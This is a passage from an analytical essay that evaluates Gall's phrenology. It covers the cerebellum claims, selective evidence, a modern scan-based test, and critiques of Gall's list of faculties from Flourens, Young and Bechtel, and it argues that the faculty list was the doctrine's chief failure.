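Gall considered one alternative, that goodness is only a lack of courage. He answered that the lack of a faculty cannot produce a positive feeling, and that many people are both quarrelsome and kind. The second answer is a good one because it rests on people who have both qualities, but neither answer is evidence that the faculty of goodness lies behind the forehead.

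### Reproduction and the cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the skull, below the hemispheres. Gall assigned the reproductive instinct to it in the 1790s and never changed his mind. He gave more evidence for this organ than for almost any other, and much of it did not come from the skull. Eling and Finger (2019) review this evidence in detail in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive*.

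Some of Gall's evidence came from comparing species, sexes and ages. He said that animals that mate have a cerebellum, while animals that reproduce without mating have nothing like one. He held that the cerebellum is larger in males, who in his view have the stronger sexual drive, and that it grows as the drive awakens at puberty. Several anatomists, among them Samuel Thomas Soemmerring, maintained that the human cerebellum is fully developed by the age of two, which would rule out growth at puberty. Gall answered that this did not agree with his observations.

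He also cited castration, injury and disease. Animals castrated young have thinner necks and, he argued, smaller cerebellums. He considered the removal of a single testicle the most decisive evidence, because he believed the opposite half of the cerebellum then visibly wastes away. He collected reports of men who became impotent after injuries to the back of the head. In some of these men, doctors found damage to the cerebellum after death. One of his own patients, a young widow, had convulsions that ended in sexual excitement. Gall held the back of her neck during the attacks and felt great heat and a large swelling there.

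While visiting a hospital, Gall heard a woman shouting obscenities and told the attendants that he would renounce all his opinions if the back of her skull was not remarkably large. A listener reported that he was right. This was closer to a test than most of what Gall did, because he made his prediction before anyone examined her head. But it was one case, nobody had defined "remarkably large" beforehand, and the attendants did not examine the patients who were not shouting.

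Eling and Finger credit Gall with understanding that several kinds of evidence together are stronger than one. The principle is sound as long as the kinds of evidence do not all share the same weakness, but many of Gall's did. He could not see the cerebellum in living people and animals, so he judged its size from the thickness of the neck and the distance between the mastoid processes, the bony knobs behind the ears. Male sex hormones, then unknown, build up the neck muscles. A bull therefore has a thicker neck than an ox, and a man usually has a thicker neck than a boy, whatever the size of the cerebellum. Gall denied that the muscles accounted for the difference. If they did, he made the same mistake when he compared stallions with geldings, males with females, and adults with children.

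In the early 1820s Flourens studied the cerebellum in another way, by removing it layer by layer, mainly from birds. At an intermediate stage the animals staggered as if drunk and had trouble standing, but seemed otherwise unaffected. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Gall dismissed this as "much more a singular idea than a true discovery", but Eling and Finger note that Flourens turned out to be right about the cerebellum and Gall wrong.

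Gall's objections to the experiments were better than his conclusion. He pointed out that a surgeon cannot remove one part of the brain without disturbing its neighbours, and can hardly repeat an operation exactly. He asked how Flourens could keep an animal without a cerebellum alive long enough to learn whether it had lost its sexual instinct. He also suggested that a part might have both a general function in sustaining the body and a special one in the mind. The discovery that the cerebellum coordinates movement does not by itself prove that it does nothing else. But Gall's objection to inferring a function from its loss also counts against his own cases of impotence after injuries to the back of the head, since accidental wounds are even less precise than a surgeon's cuts.

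### Selected cases and missing counts

Gall's procedure could lead him to identify an organ where none existed. Suppose one person in five in a town has a noticeable bump at the temple, and the bump is unrelated to stealing. The table gives invented numbers for such a town.

| | Prominence at the temple | No prominence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Other people | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

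A collector in this town could fill a cabinet with the skulls of forty thieves who all had the prominence and some honest people who lacked it. The contrast would impress any visitor, but only the complete table shows that the prominence is equally common in both groups. To test the link, we need to compare the proportion of thieves who have the prominence with the proportion of other people who have it. Spurzheim gives neither proportion for any of the three organs.

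Spurzheim was aware of the complaint that the doctrine rested on individual cases. He answered that no anatomist has seen the inside of every human body either, yet everyone accepts that the organs of the chest and abdomen lie in the same position in people whom nobody has dissected. But ten dissections are enough to show where the liver is because it is in nearly the same place each time. Gall claimed that two things vary together across people who differ in both, and a string of agreeing examples cannot establish that. Spurzheim also said that he and Gall had repeated their observations on their travels, but using the same method in more cities only produces more examples of the same kind.

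Gall also chose his cases in a way that made them even more likely to agree with his theory. Bauerle (2026), in *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, lists some of the evidence for the organ of murder, which Gall put above the ears: the skulls of carnivores, a student who liked torturing animals, a public executioner and a butcher. The student fits the description, but the executioner and the butcher killed for a living, and may have inherited their trades or needed the money. Gall could count a butcher with a prominence above the ears as a case of the disposition, and had no reason to notice a butcher without one.

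He also searched the whole head before he chose a place for an organ. Suppose he compares three busts of musicians at thirty places, and each place is prominent in one head in five by chance. The probability that all three busts are prominent at one particular place is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. The probability that they agree at one or more of the thirty places is 1 − (124/125)³⁰, or about 21 per cent, if the places vary independently. A researcher who repeated this for 27 talents could expect to find five or six organs that do not exist. Further heads would expose the false ones, but only if he examined them without knowing whose they were. Gall usually knew the person's reputation when he felt the head, and he judged by touch what counted as a prominence. Bauerle adds that Gall never claimed to know the exact boundaries of his organs, so he could count a bump slightly to one side as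 a success.

### How Gall and Spurzheim explained exceptions

Gall had once abandoned the idea that a triangular forehead was a sign of musical talent because some great musicians did not have one. He and Spurzheim were less strict about exceptions to the organs they proposed.

The organ of property is the clearest example. Spurzheim conceded that many people have a large organ and do not steal. He explained that theft results when the organ is extremely active and other faculties do not direct it. He said Gall had found the organ in hardened thieves because in them it was very large while the other organs were very small. An honest man with the same prominence is therefore not evidence against the organ, since his other organs restrain it. Gall also said that when he met someone in society with a large organ, he could not know whether that person had ever stolen anything.

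Spurzheim allowed for the opposite exception as well. He had never seen anyone mad with pride who did not have a large organ of self-love. Yet he thought that partial insanity did not always need a very large organ, because one of ordinary size might become unusually irritable. Between them, these explanations cover every possible head:

| | Thief | Not a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Large organ | Confirms the organ | Other faculties restrain it, or the thefts are unknown |
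| Small organ | The organ is unusually active | Confirms the organ |

Spurzheim did not apply the irritable organ to thieves himself, but nothing in his reasoning prevents it.

An appeal to other organs is not unreasonable in itself, because people do have conflicting inclinations. A greedy man may be too timid or too scrupulous to steal. Gall could have made the explanation testable by measuring the other organs first and stating how much caution or conscience offsets a given amount of acquisitiveness. He could then have predicted which people with large organs of property would steal. Spurzheim's discussion of theft contains no such rule, so he could name the restraining organ after he knew how the person had behaved.

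### A test on modern scans

In *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) made the counts that Gall had not. They used brain scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 (2,693 of them men) from the first public release by the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They wrote light-heartedly and expected to find nothing, but they used standard brain-imaging methods.

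Software extracted the outer surface of each head from the scan and aligned the surfaces so that the same point could be compared across people. The analysis excluded the area below the nose. At each of 40,962 points, it calculated how strongly the surface curved outwards or inwards, then smoothed the result over about half the width of a fingertip. This measurement replaced the phrenologist's examination by hand and did not depend on knowing anything about the person.

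They then looked for stand-ins for Gall's 27 faculties among the study's questionnaires and tests, and found them for 23. They used a person's number of sexual partners for the reproductive instinct, the number of vehicles in the household for the sense of property, and work for a charity for benevolence. Some choices were jokes, such as eating beef for the urge to murder and being a scientist for cunning.

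Parker Jones and colleagues did not test all 23 faculties. They dropped measures with small numbers, since too few participants were poets, bankers or charity workers. Their list of dropped faculties has twelve entries, but one is mechanical skill, which they had measured by grip strength and not by a yes-or-no question about a rare job, so it may not have been dropped. They therefore tested either eleven or twelve faculties. Of the three organs discussed above, they included property and reproduction but not benevolence.

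For each faculty, they estimated the association between the stand-in and the curvature at every point on the head, allowing for age and sex. With some forty thousand points and about a dozen faculties, chance alone would produce many apparent organs, just as it could among Gall's busts. They therefore corrected the significance threshold of 0.05 for the number of points and the number of faculties. No association passed it. On the uncorrected map for sexual partners, the area they picked out was at the front of the head, whereas phrenologists had put the organ at the back.

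A second analysis tested the claim that the skull follows the shape of the brain. Parker Jones and colleagues measured how much folded cortex lies beneath each part of the scalp and compared this with the curvature above it. The two were almost unrelated. They report that the strongest effect explained about 0.025 per cent of the variance, but also that 97.5 per cent remained unexplained, which implies 2.5 per cent. Both figures are very small. The largest effects were around the face. The amount of folding only approximates what phrenologists had in mind, because they thought that individual convolutions pushed the skull outwards.

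These results are strong evidence against reading character from bumps. In a sample of 5,724, a correlation of 0.1 is more than seven standard errors from zero, so it would very probably have passed the corrected threshold if most participants had answered the question. Yet a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only one per cent of the differences between people, far too little for anyone to judge character by touch. Spurzheim's restraining organs would not be an adequate defence of the doctrine. If caution sometimes masks acquisitiveness, the average association between the prominence and the behaviour becomes weaker, but it disappears only if the masking cancels it exactly.

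The study is weaker as evidence about particular faculties. The number of vehicles in a household depends on income, the number of adults and access to a bus, and a miser may own none, so a prominence that tracked acquisitiveness perfectly might still correlate only weakly with vehicle ownership. The test for reproduction has a further problem, because Gall judged the cerebellum by the breadth of the head behind the ears and the thickness of the neck, and local curvature measures neither.

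The scans also cannot show whether property or benevolence belongs on a list of faculties. Parker Jones and colleagues related their measures to the scalp, not the brain. They would find no correlation if benevolence were a single faculty whose organ left no mark on the skull, or if it were a loose name for many different processes. A positive result would not have settled the matter either. They point out that good nutrition in childhood might both raise intelligence scores and make the skull grow, which would correlate the two. Someone who felt the heads of well-fed and badly fed children might then mistake the effect of nutrition for evidence of an organ of intelligence.

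## Character traits and the operations of brain parts

When Gall assigned a faculty to the wrong part of the brain, the mistake is easy to recognise once someone finds out what that part does. For example, he put the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. A mistaken division of the mind into faculties is harder to recognise, because every faculty on Gall's list may be real in some sense. People do differ in how kind they are and how inclined they are to save money.

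A functional decomposition is the claim that a system produces its behaviour by carrying out the listed operations, which is stronger than the claim that the listed things exist. If the system does not work that way, the decomposition is mistaken, and assigning the operations to different parts cannot correct it.

### Four faults in a list of faculties

A list of faculties can be mistaken in at least four ways:

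1. It takes a trait for a component operation.
2. It explains a behaviour by a power whose definition is the power to produce that behaviour.
3. It groups under one name behaviours that have different causes.
4. Its boundaries follow moral or social interests.

Speed in dogs shows the difference between a trait, which is a way in which individuals differ, and a component operation, which is something a body part does. Greyhounds are faster than bulldogs, breeders can select the fastest, and a lame leg can end a dog's speed without affecting its hearing or appetite. Like skill in cooking, speed would pass most of Spurzheim's tests for a primitive faculty. But no anatomist looks for an organ of speed, because a dog's speed depends on many parts working well together, including muscles that contract, lungs that take in oxygen, and a heart that pumps blood.

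Gall defended his theory of brain organs by comparing the brain with the rest of the body. In a passage that Young quotes, Gall asks why nature should have built a special apparatus for every other function and made an exception of the brain. The comparison supports the idea that the brain has specialised parts, but it counts against many of the faculties Gall chose, because bodily organs perform operations and don't correspond to character traits. The stomach churns food and the liver produces bile, but the body has no organ of gluttony, even though some people are greedier than others all their lives.

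Explaining behaviour by a character trait can also be circular. If a man's neighbours infer from his thefts that he has a strong propensity to steal, and then explain the thefts by that propensity, they have mostly restated what they saw. Their explanation does imply that he will steal again and that hunger was not his only reason, but it does not tell anyone how he comes to steal. Whenever Gall attributed theft to a large convolution at the temple, his explanation could be false but was not circular, because an anatomist could measure the convolution without knowing about the thefts.

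A single medical name can cover conditions with different causes. Physicians once treated dropsy, a swelling of the body with fluid, as one disease, but a failing heart, failing kidneys and a damaged liver can all produce it. Foxglove, which acts on the heart, therefore helped some patients but not others. Physicians had grouped these cases because the symptoms were similar, not because they had a moral interest in doing so.

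A category that people define by their moral or social interests is more like the gardener's word "weed", which covers any plant that grows where people do not want it. A botanist would find no structure that all weeds share. Such categories can also separate things that belong together. A dandelion is a weed in a lawn but a salad crop in a vegetable bed.

### Flourens on the faculties

In *Phrenology Examined*, Flourens attacked Gall's list of faculties as well as the organs. Gall had written that once we grant animals certain fundamental faculties, we can understand the dog that hunts with passion, the weasel that strangles poultry and the nightingale that sings beside his mate. Flourens replied that Gall had merely observed a taste or a talent and produced a faculty to match. "Your faculty is only a word,—it is the name of the fact," he wrote, arguing that the behavior was still unexplained.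 He compared the faculties with the "animal spirits" of the seventeenth century and with the vital principle of the physician Barthez, which had also been used to explain everything.

Flourens also complained that Gall had grouped passions, instincts and intellectual powers under one title, confused the carnivorous instinct with courage, and treated conscience as a modification of benevolence. He saw signs of doubt in Gall's description of firmness, the last faculty on his list, as properly "neither a penchant nor a faculty" but a mode of being that gives a man his character. This admission is more damaging than Flourens noticed, because a mode of being that distinguishes one person from another is a trait. Gall had come close to saying that one of his 27 faculties was not the kind of thing that could have an organ.

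Flourens objected mainly that Gall had destroyed the unity of the mind. If each faculty has its own perception, memory, judgment and imagination, he reasoned, there must be 27 memories and 27 judgments, and a person becomes a collection of little understandings. He cited Descartes, who had warned that talk of many faculties would encourage the ignorant to imagine as many "little entities in the soul". Flourens also appealed to consciousness against Gall, arguing that each of us feels that he is one and that he is free.

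The appeal to consciousness is weak. Recognising a spoken word also feels like a single act, but people cannot tell from that feeling how many steps are involved. Gall also had a good answer, which Flourens quotes. The traditional philosophers themselves listed several faculties, such as understanding, will and memory, and Gall asked why his could not be modifications of a single faculty if theirs could. Flourens took this as a concession that there is only one faculty. But if the unity of the mind is compatible with either list, it gives no reason to prefer the older one.

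Flourens's charge about words could also be made against him. He held that reason and will are "primary powers of thought" rather than results of anything else, and that the cerebral hemispheres are the seat of intelligence. Saying that people choose because they have a power of choosing is no more informative than saying that weasels kill because they have an instinct to kill.

Flourens's operations on animals did not settle whether intelligence is a single faculty. Young points out in *The Functions of the Brain* that Flourens cut successive slices from the hemispheres without regard to the boundaries of Gall's organs. Even if Gall's map had been correct, the slices would have cut through several organs at once, and all the faculties would have weakened together.

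### The phrenologists' reply

In March 1846 a reviewer of Flourens's book declared "We are phrenologists" and promised to give up the doctrine if it proved unsound. The reviewer reprinted long extracts and called Flourens's objections "weighty", but did not think them fatal. The reviewer thought phrenologists themselves were doing the most to shake public faith in the doctrine. They had presented Gall's chart of the head as a true map of the brain, and then Spurzheim's altered chart as beyond doubt. Now the anatomist Vimont, himself a phrenologist, was warning readers that Gall's chart would mislead them. Others had raised the number of organs from 27 to more than two hundred, covering the face and neck as well as the skull. The reviewer concluded that phrenology mixed truth with error, and that further observations would lead to better charts.

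This reply addresses the map but not the list. The extracts do not include the passage in which Flourens calls a faculty only a word, and the reviewer does not answer it elsewhere. Yet the growth in the number of organs is what we would expect from that passage. If an observer may introduce a faculty for every peculiarity he notices, more observation will produce more faculties without showing which of them are real.

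### Young on classification and cause

Young accepts the charge of circularity but thinks Gall started with a better approach. Gall treated the mind as a set of functions of the brain, comparable to those of other organs, and asked what part they play in how an animal lives in its surroundings. According to Young, he then retreated into a faculty psychology when he worked out the details. Gall used "function" as a heading for related behaviours, and then treated the heading as their cause.

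In *The Functions of the Brain*, Young describes how Gall reasoned from a striking behaviour to a faculty, from the faculty to an organ in the cortex, and from the organ to a prominence on the skull. Gall thought causation ran in the opposite direction, from organ to faculty to behaviour.

Without the faculty, this chain still contains the testable claim that people who behave in a certain way have a certain part of the brain enlarged. The faculty adds only a decision about which behaviours belong together. Gall needed that decision to treat a hamster's store and a burglar's loot as evidence about the same organ. The faculty is therefore more important than the word "circular" suggests, because grouping the behaviours badly spoils every later comparison of heads.

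Young compares Gall with the physician in Molière's comedy who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also quotes the second-century physician Galen, who used such words more modestly and wrote that we speak of a faculty as long as we do not know the true nature of the cause. In this sense, "faculty" is a placeholder for a cause that somebody may find later. Gall's habit of giving one faculty several names suggests that he sometimes used the word this way. But even someone who uses it as a placeholder assumes that there is one cause to find.

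Gall also wanted faculties that would explain how individuals and species differ, and this led him away from component operations. Nearly everyone can keep upright and combine the images from two eyes into one. Almost everything people do depends on such abilities, but they seldom help us to tell a generous person from a mean one, so anyone who chooses faculties because they vary will overlook them and list mostly traits.

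### Direct and complex localization

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson are more charitable to Gall's kind of hypothesis in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), their book on how biologists find mechanisms. They treat decomposition and localization as a heuristic, which saves work but can fail. As Ylikoski explains their account, biologists who use this heuristic assume that what happens inside each part of a system affects that part more than its interactions with other parts do. This lets them study one part at a time, but the method will give wrong answers about a system if the assumption is wrong for it.

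Gall's localizations were direct, meaning that each assigned a whole ability to one part of the brain. Bechtel and Richardson object that even a correct direct localization identifies what produces an effect without explaining how. Molière's example of opium illustrates this. Around 1805 the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine, the substance in opium that puts people to sleep. This was a real discovery, because a single ingredient did turn out to be responsible, but it didn't explain how morphine makes people sleep. Similarly, if Gall had been right about the organ of property, he would have identified a piece of brain under the temple that made people acquire things, without knowing how it did so.

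In a complex localization, researchers divide an ability into simpler tasks, and keep dividing until they reach operations that particular brain parts can perform. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* describes how this happened with vision. In 1881 the physiologist Hermann Munk assigned basic visual processes to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, because animals with damage there lost their sight. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in this region and found that the cells seemed only to pick out edges. Researchers then found areas further forward in the brain that respond to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects. Munk's localization was roughly correct, but "seeing" was not a good description of what his region does.

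Direct localizations can therefore be useful as first guesses. Ylikoski writes that when one fails, researchers learn either that they have divided the task wrongly or that they have not divided it far enough. A simple hypothesis is best for this purpose because there are fewer ways for it to fail. Bechtel similarly defends cognitive neuroscience in *Decomposing the brain* (2002), where he expects progress to come from revising decompositions that are at first too simple or incorrect. On this view, it was reasonable for Gall to begin with one organ for each faculty, but his method went wrong because he explained away the exceptions and so had no occasion to divide the faculties differently.

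Gall and Spurzheim used illness as a test for separate faculties. In *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt warns against the related mistake of inferring a part's function from what goes wrong without it. An engine sputters when a spark plug is missing, but a spark plug is not a "sputter suppressor". That inference would lead us to conclude that a man who began to steal after a brain injury had lost an organ of honesty. He might instead have lost the ability to foresee punishment, to notice that the goods belong to someone or to stop a movement he has begun.

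Wimsatt also lists as a fallacy the assumption that each recognisable part has one function and each function one part, since a part can contribute to several functions and several parts can share one. Another fallacy is to impose the wrong functional categories on a system because we suppose we already know what it does. Gall's treatment of pride and property comes close to this. He knew from ordinary life what proud and acquisitive people do, and assumed that the brain must divide its work along the same lines.

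### Phenomena and operations

Bechtel's *Mental Mechanisms* (2008) distinguishes two ways of decomposing memory. A phenomenal decomposition divides memory into types, such as memory for facts and memory for skills like riding a bicycle. A mechanistic decomposition divides it into the operations by which a person remembers anything. These operations would explain the types, so even an excellent list of types would not explain how memory works.

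Gall's division of memory into separate memories for places, persons and words is a phenomenal decomposition, and it may be a good one. It reflects the fact that people remember some things better than others. His mistake was to assign each type of memory to its own part of the brain, when two types might use the same operations on different material.

In a good mechanistic decomposition, the operations must differ in kind from the behaviour they explain, and they must produce that behaviour when organised together. For example, a thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature because a metal strip bends as it warms, which opens a switch and turns off the boiler. None of these parts keeps the temperature steady by itself. If one did, we would still have to explain how. The way the parts are organised also matters, because if the same strip closed the switch as it warmed, the boiler would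 go on heating the house.

Gall's list does badly on the first condition, since it explains cunning by a faculty of cunning. It also does badly on organisation. Bechtel explains that a system whose components work entirely independently is an aggregate rather than a mechanism, because the components do not cooperate to produce anything. Gall's faculties, each with its own perception and memory, are close to being an aggregate. He did allow the higher faculties to combine in weighing motives. But weighing motives itself needs explaining, and in a passage that Flourens quotes, Gall insists that there can be no organ of the will. The one specific rule of cooperation that Flourens mentions is about distance. Gall thought that historical painters are seldom good colourists because the organ of the arts lies far from the organ of colour.

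Flourens's complaint about unity is better made without relying on an indivisible soul. A man who wants a coat and fears the police will either take the coat or leave it. Some process has to turn his two inclinations into one action, and Gall's list of faculties does not include it.

Finding the right operations is difficult for modern researchers too. In *The Challenge of Characterizing Operations in the Mechanisms Underlying Behavior* (2005), Bechtel argues that researchers trying to explain behaviour have modelled its component operations either on whole psychological activities or on low-level neural processes. He compares them to early physiological chemists, who could study how yeast turns sugar into alcohol by counting the atoms before and after, or by imagining smaller fermentations inside the large one. The explanation came from intermediate steps that chemists could not have worked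 out from the concept of fermentation alone, such as attaching a phosphate group to a sugar molecule and later splitting the molecule in two.

### An illustration: acquisitiveness

Spurzheim's organ of acquisitiveness was supposed to explain why squirrels store nuts, misers save money and thieves steal. The table lists operations that might produce each behaviour. The list is an illustration based on common knowledge of the three behaviours, and experiments might well lead to a different one.

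| Possible operation | Squirrel's store | Miser's savings | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an object a value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responding to the season | Yes | No | No |
| Carrying out an inborn routine of digging and covering | Yes | No | No |
| Remembering a hiding place | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Holding back from using a thing now | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Imagining future poverty | Doubtful | Yes | Sometimes |
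| Keeping a running total | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Recognising that a thing belongs to somebody | Doubtful | Yes | Usually |
| Judging whether anyone is watching | Perhaps | Sometimes | Usually |
| Setting the risk of punishment against the gain | No | No | Often |

Only the first operation clearly occurs in all three columns, and it also occurs in many other behaviours. An animal gives value to food when it eats and to a mate when it courts, and a person gives value to a book when choosing it. A part of the brain that performed this operation would have no special connection with acquisition. The same applies to holding back, which both misers and dieters do. The more distinctive operations, such as burying nuts and keeping a total, each occur in only one column.

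A defender of the organ could propose that it coordinates the other operations, but it is hard to say what its jobs in the squirrel and the miser would have in common apart from the name. In the squirrel it would have to respond to autumn and trigger digging, while in the miser it would have to respond to a bank statement and prevent spending.

A more promising idea is that some part of the brain raises the value of an object because one already has it. This is a definite operation that could be stronger in some people than in others, and it might explain why misers and collectors find it hard to let things go. It would not explain Spurzheim's regimental chaplain, who stole handkerchiefs and gladly gave them back. The word "acquisitiveness" covers both getting things and keeping them, but a person can be inclined to do one without the other.

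The table therefore shows no obvious function for a single organ, though it cannot prove that no such organ exists. Suppose that a change in one small brain area made squirrels stop storing food, and that a change in the corresponding area in people made misers spend freely and compulsive thieves lose interest in stealing, while all of them went on eating, courting and choosing as before. That would be good evidence for something like Spurzheim's organ, and researchers would then want to know what the area does.

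Acquisitiveness also shows that one can correct some of the four faults and leave others untouched. Theft is partly a matter of law. If two people want identical coats equally and carry them out of a shop in the same way, only the one who did not pay is a thief. Spurzheim dealt with this problem by replacing Gall's "tendency to steal" with a morally neutral word, but the new word still grouped storing, saving and stealing together. Giving each of these its own faculty would have improved the grouping but left each explanation circular. He could have avoided this circularity by identifying each faculty through the size of a piece of brain. Even then, he would have been assigning traits to parts of the brain without describing what any of those parts does.

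### In defence of the faculties

The criticism does not show that traits are unreal or have no basis in the brain. Parents may pass a trait on to their children, and it may vary independently of other traits, as speed does in dogs. Gall was entitled to use such facts against the followers of Condillac, who attributed differences between people to experience, but he needed further evidence to conclude that each trait has an organ.

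Some traits may even depend mainly on one part. Suppose two houses are identical except that the thermostat in one is set four degrees higher. That house is always warmer, and an investigator could correctly trace the whole difference to the thermostat, but would be mistaken to conclude that the thermostat produces the heat, which comes from the boiler.

Geneticists faced the same distinction early on. Wimsatt quotes Thomas Hunt Morgan, who wrote in 1916 that a character is the "product" of a hereditary factor only in the sense that it is the factor's most conspicuous effect. Morgan knew that one factor may affect several parts of the body. Likewise, if a difference in one part of the brain made some people more acquisitive, it might also affect much else about them, and acquisitiveness might be only the most noticeable effect.

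Young offers another kind of defence, pointing out that later researchers have studied and tried to localize many of the functions on Gall's list, including maternal behaviour, verbal memory, music, numerical ability and conscience. Gall was evidently good at choosing problems to study. But Young declines to list all the later studies, because the terms have changed meaning so much that the list would be "an elaborate pun". Researchers can also study maternal behaviour even if no single part of the brain produces it.

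A good decomposition also doesn't have to assign every operation to a part that does nothing else. According to Ylikoski, a complex localization may spread an ability over several regions, and one region may serve several abilities. Bechtel goes further and argues that what a part does can vary considerably with its connections to other active parts. It would be unfair to reject Gall's faculties merely because the brain has no sharply separate organ for each of them, since many respectable operations don't have one either.

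The strongest defence of Gall is that parts of the brain do specialise in particular subject matters, such as colour and motion. His sense of colours, taken as a rough guess about the kind of work to look for, has held up much better than his organ of pride. An area that responds to colour works on a particular kind of input, so it can be specialised for one domain and still perform a component operation.

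The same defence doesn't seem to work for benevolence. Perhaps some part of the brain specialises in detecting distress in other people, and works better in some of us than in others. Kind people would need it, but so would a torturer, who has to know when he is causing pain. The part would serve both compassion and cruelty, which Gall assigned to opposite ends of his list.

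## Whether the list of faculties was the chief failure

Gall's faculty of benevolence supports the view that organology failed mainly because of its list of faculties. His faculty of colour supports it less well, because parts of the brain do specialise in colour. Several of Gall's mistakes also had nothing to do with the list.

### The argument in steps

1. Gall claimed that each faculty on his list has its own organ in the brain, which produces that faculty and no other.
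2. Such a claim can be true only if the faculty is a job that one part of the brain could do.
3. Most faculties on the list are not jobs of this sort. They are traits, or groups of behaviours with different causes.
4. Most of Gall's claims about organs would therefore have been false wherever he put the organs and however well he measured them.
5. His other mistakes were mistakes of measuring and testing, which later researchers could correct without changing the list.
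6. The list was therefore the chief failure.

One part of the brain may still account for the difference between generous and mean people, as the thermostat accounts for the difference between the two houses. But this is a weaker claim than Gall's, because he held that the organ produces the faculty.

Of the 27 faculties on Gall's list, perhaps ten look like jobs for a specialised part of the brain. The strongest candidates are the 12th to the 18th: places, persons, words, language, colours, sounds and numbers. Reproduction and the love of offspring are also fair candidates, because hormones act on particular parts of the brain to bring about mating and parental care. The urge to kill might be another, since electrical stimulation deep in the brain can make a cat attack a rat. The other 17, which include pride, vanity, wit, firmness and religion, make up most of the list. Other people would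 draw the line elsewhere, but they would have to accept four more faculties as candidates before that stopped being true.

The conclusion is the least secure step, because "chief" can mean different things. Gall's chief fault could be the one that better instruments would not have removed, the one his contemporaries noticed, or the one that did most to produce his false claims. Correcting his faults one at a time, in imagination or with historical evidence, shows that these were different faults.

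### Perfect measurement with the same faculties

Suppose Gall had kept his list of faculties but could see exactly what every part of a living brain was doing. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has proposed a similar thought experiment. He imagines that functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, had been invented in the 1860s instead of the 1990s. Without modern cognitive psychology to guide them, the first researchers to use it would have taken their categories from the faculty psychology of Reid and Stewart.

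They would almost certainly have found a place in the brain for each faculty. An imaging experiment usually compares two tasks and shows where the brain is more active during one than during the other. If the tasks require people to do different things, a sensitive enough scanner will detect a difference somewhere.

The same would happen with Gall's list. To find the organ of property, an experimenter might ask people to decide whether to keep a coin or give it away, and compare this with merely looking at the coin. Deciding requires them to value the coin, remember that it is theirs and perhaps resist an impulse, so three brain areas might become more active. The experimenter could publish a picture of these areas as the organ of property, and nothing in it would show that he had grouped three operations together and named them after the situation he happened to choose.

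Parker Jones and colleagues pair four of Gall's faculties with modern imaging results. They pair ambition and vanity with judgments about oneself as against others, which activate the medial prefrontal cortex, and circumspection with the avoidance of harm, which is associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens. They link arithmetic to the angular gyrus, and they pair the reproductive instinct with looking at a romantic partner, which is associated with the basal ganglia. With modern imaging, Gall could have drawn a new map that kept vanity and circumspection as faculties but looked far better supported than his old one.

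Good instruments can also expose a bad list, however. The experimenter could check whether the areas for property are active in other tasks. If one of them responded as strongly to refusing a second slice of cake as to holding on to the coin, he would have a reason to stop assigning it to an organ of property. But he would have to compare the faculties with one another and be willing to revise them. Gall explained away his exceptions, so he would probably have used a scanner to fill in his chart rather than test it.

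Flourens came close to running this test in the 1820s, though with the older faculties instead of Gall's. He operated directly on the brain and ignored the skull. As Young describes, he chose young animals, kept the bleeding to a minimum and waited for the effects of the operation itself to pass. One of his hens lived for months without her cerebral lobes. He starved her for up to three days and then held food under her beak, but she did not eat. When he put sand in her beak, she swallowed it as she would have grain.

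Flourens concluded that animals without these lobes have no perception, judgment, memory or will. He reasoned that will requires judgment, judgment requires memory and memory requires perception. Young objects that the observations don't support these sweeping conclusions or the categories Flourens used to state them. The hen had clearly lost something, but Flourens took his names for what it had lost from philosophy. His method was much better than Gall's, but his list of faculties explained even less about how animals differ.

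For speech, however, better evidence was enough for a real discovery. Physicians had long known that people could lose their speech after a stroke or a head wound. Engelhardt (2019), in *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, counts at least 13 cases of speech loss with right-sided paralysis among the patients of the Swiss physician Johannes Jakob Wepfer, who died in 1695. Wepfer and most later physicians who described similar patients drew no conclusion about where speech is located. In 1825 the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, an admirer of Gall, collected such cases and proposed an organ of speech in the frontal lobes. Between 1861 and 1865 Paul Broca traced the loss of articulate speech to a small area at the back of the left frontal lobe.

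Young calls Broca's work an application of Gall's localizations. Broca kept the faculty of language and Gall's rough idea of its position, but he examined the brains of dead patients instead of the skulls of living people. In this case Gall's list of faculties was the useful part of his doctrine, because it gave Bouillaud a reason to look for a pattern in cases that others had recorded without comment.

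### Corrected faculties with the same skulls

Even with an excellent list of faculties, such as detecting edges, judging the direction of a movement and stopping an action already begun, Gall could not have located them by feeling heads. The area that detects edges lies mostly in a deep fold on the inner face of each hemisphere. The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, is buried in the temporal lobe, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, thirst and mating, lies at the base of the brain. The skull does not closely follow the brain's outer surface, and even if it did, these parts could not raise a bump on it.

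Gall would also have had trouble choosing whose head to feel, because nobody has a reputation for detecting edges. Anyone restricted to cranioscopy would soon have gone back to traits people are known for, such as pride, wit and cunning. The argument in steps treats the list and the measurements as separate mistakes, but Gall listed traits partly because of how he measured.

Some writers think Gall's main error was about skulls. The London Review of Books essay *whirring away* calls his assumption that the contours of the cranium reflect the sizes of the organs his crucial mistake. It was certainly enough to ruin his practice of reading character from heads. But the faulty list of faculties was also enough to ruin the doctrine for most of the faculties, so correcting either mistake alone would not have saved it.

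A bad list of faculties is harder to discover than a useless instrument. A researcher who counts honestly with a useless instrument will find nothing, even if his list is good, and so he learns that something is wrong. But if the instrument is excellent, he may find a result for every entry on a bad list and have no reason to suspect the list.

### The same faculties and skulls with honest counts

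According to the W. W. Norton textbook, Gall proposed an organ of property after studying a gang of poor boys he had befriended, who ran errands for him. Some of them boasted of petty thefts, while others disliked stealing. When he measured their heads, he found that the committed thieves had prominences just above and in front of the ears, where the honest boys' heads were flat.

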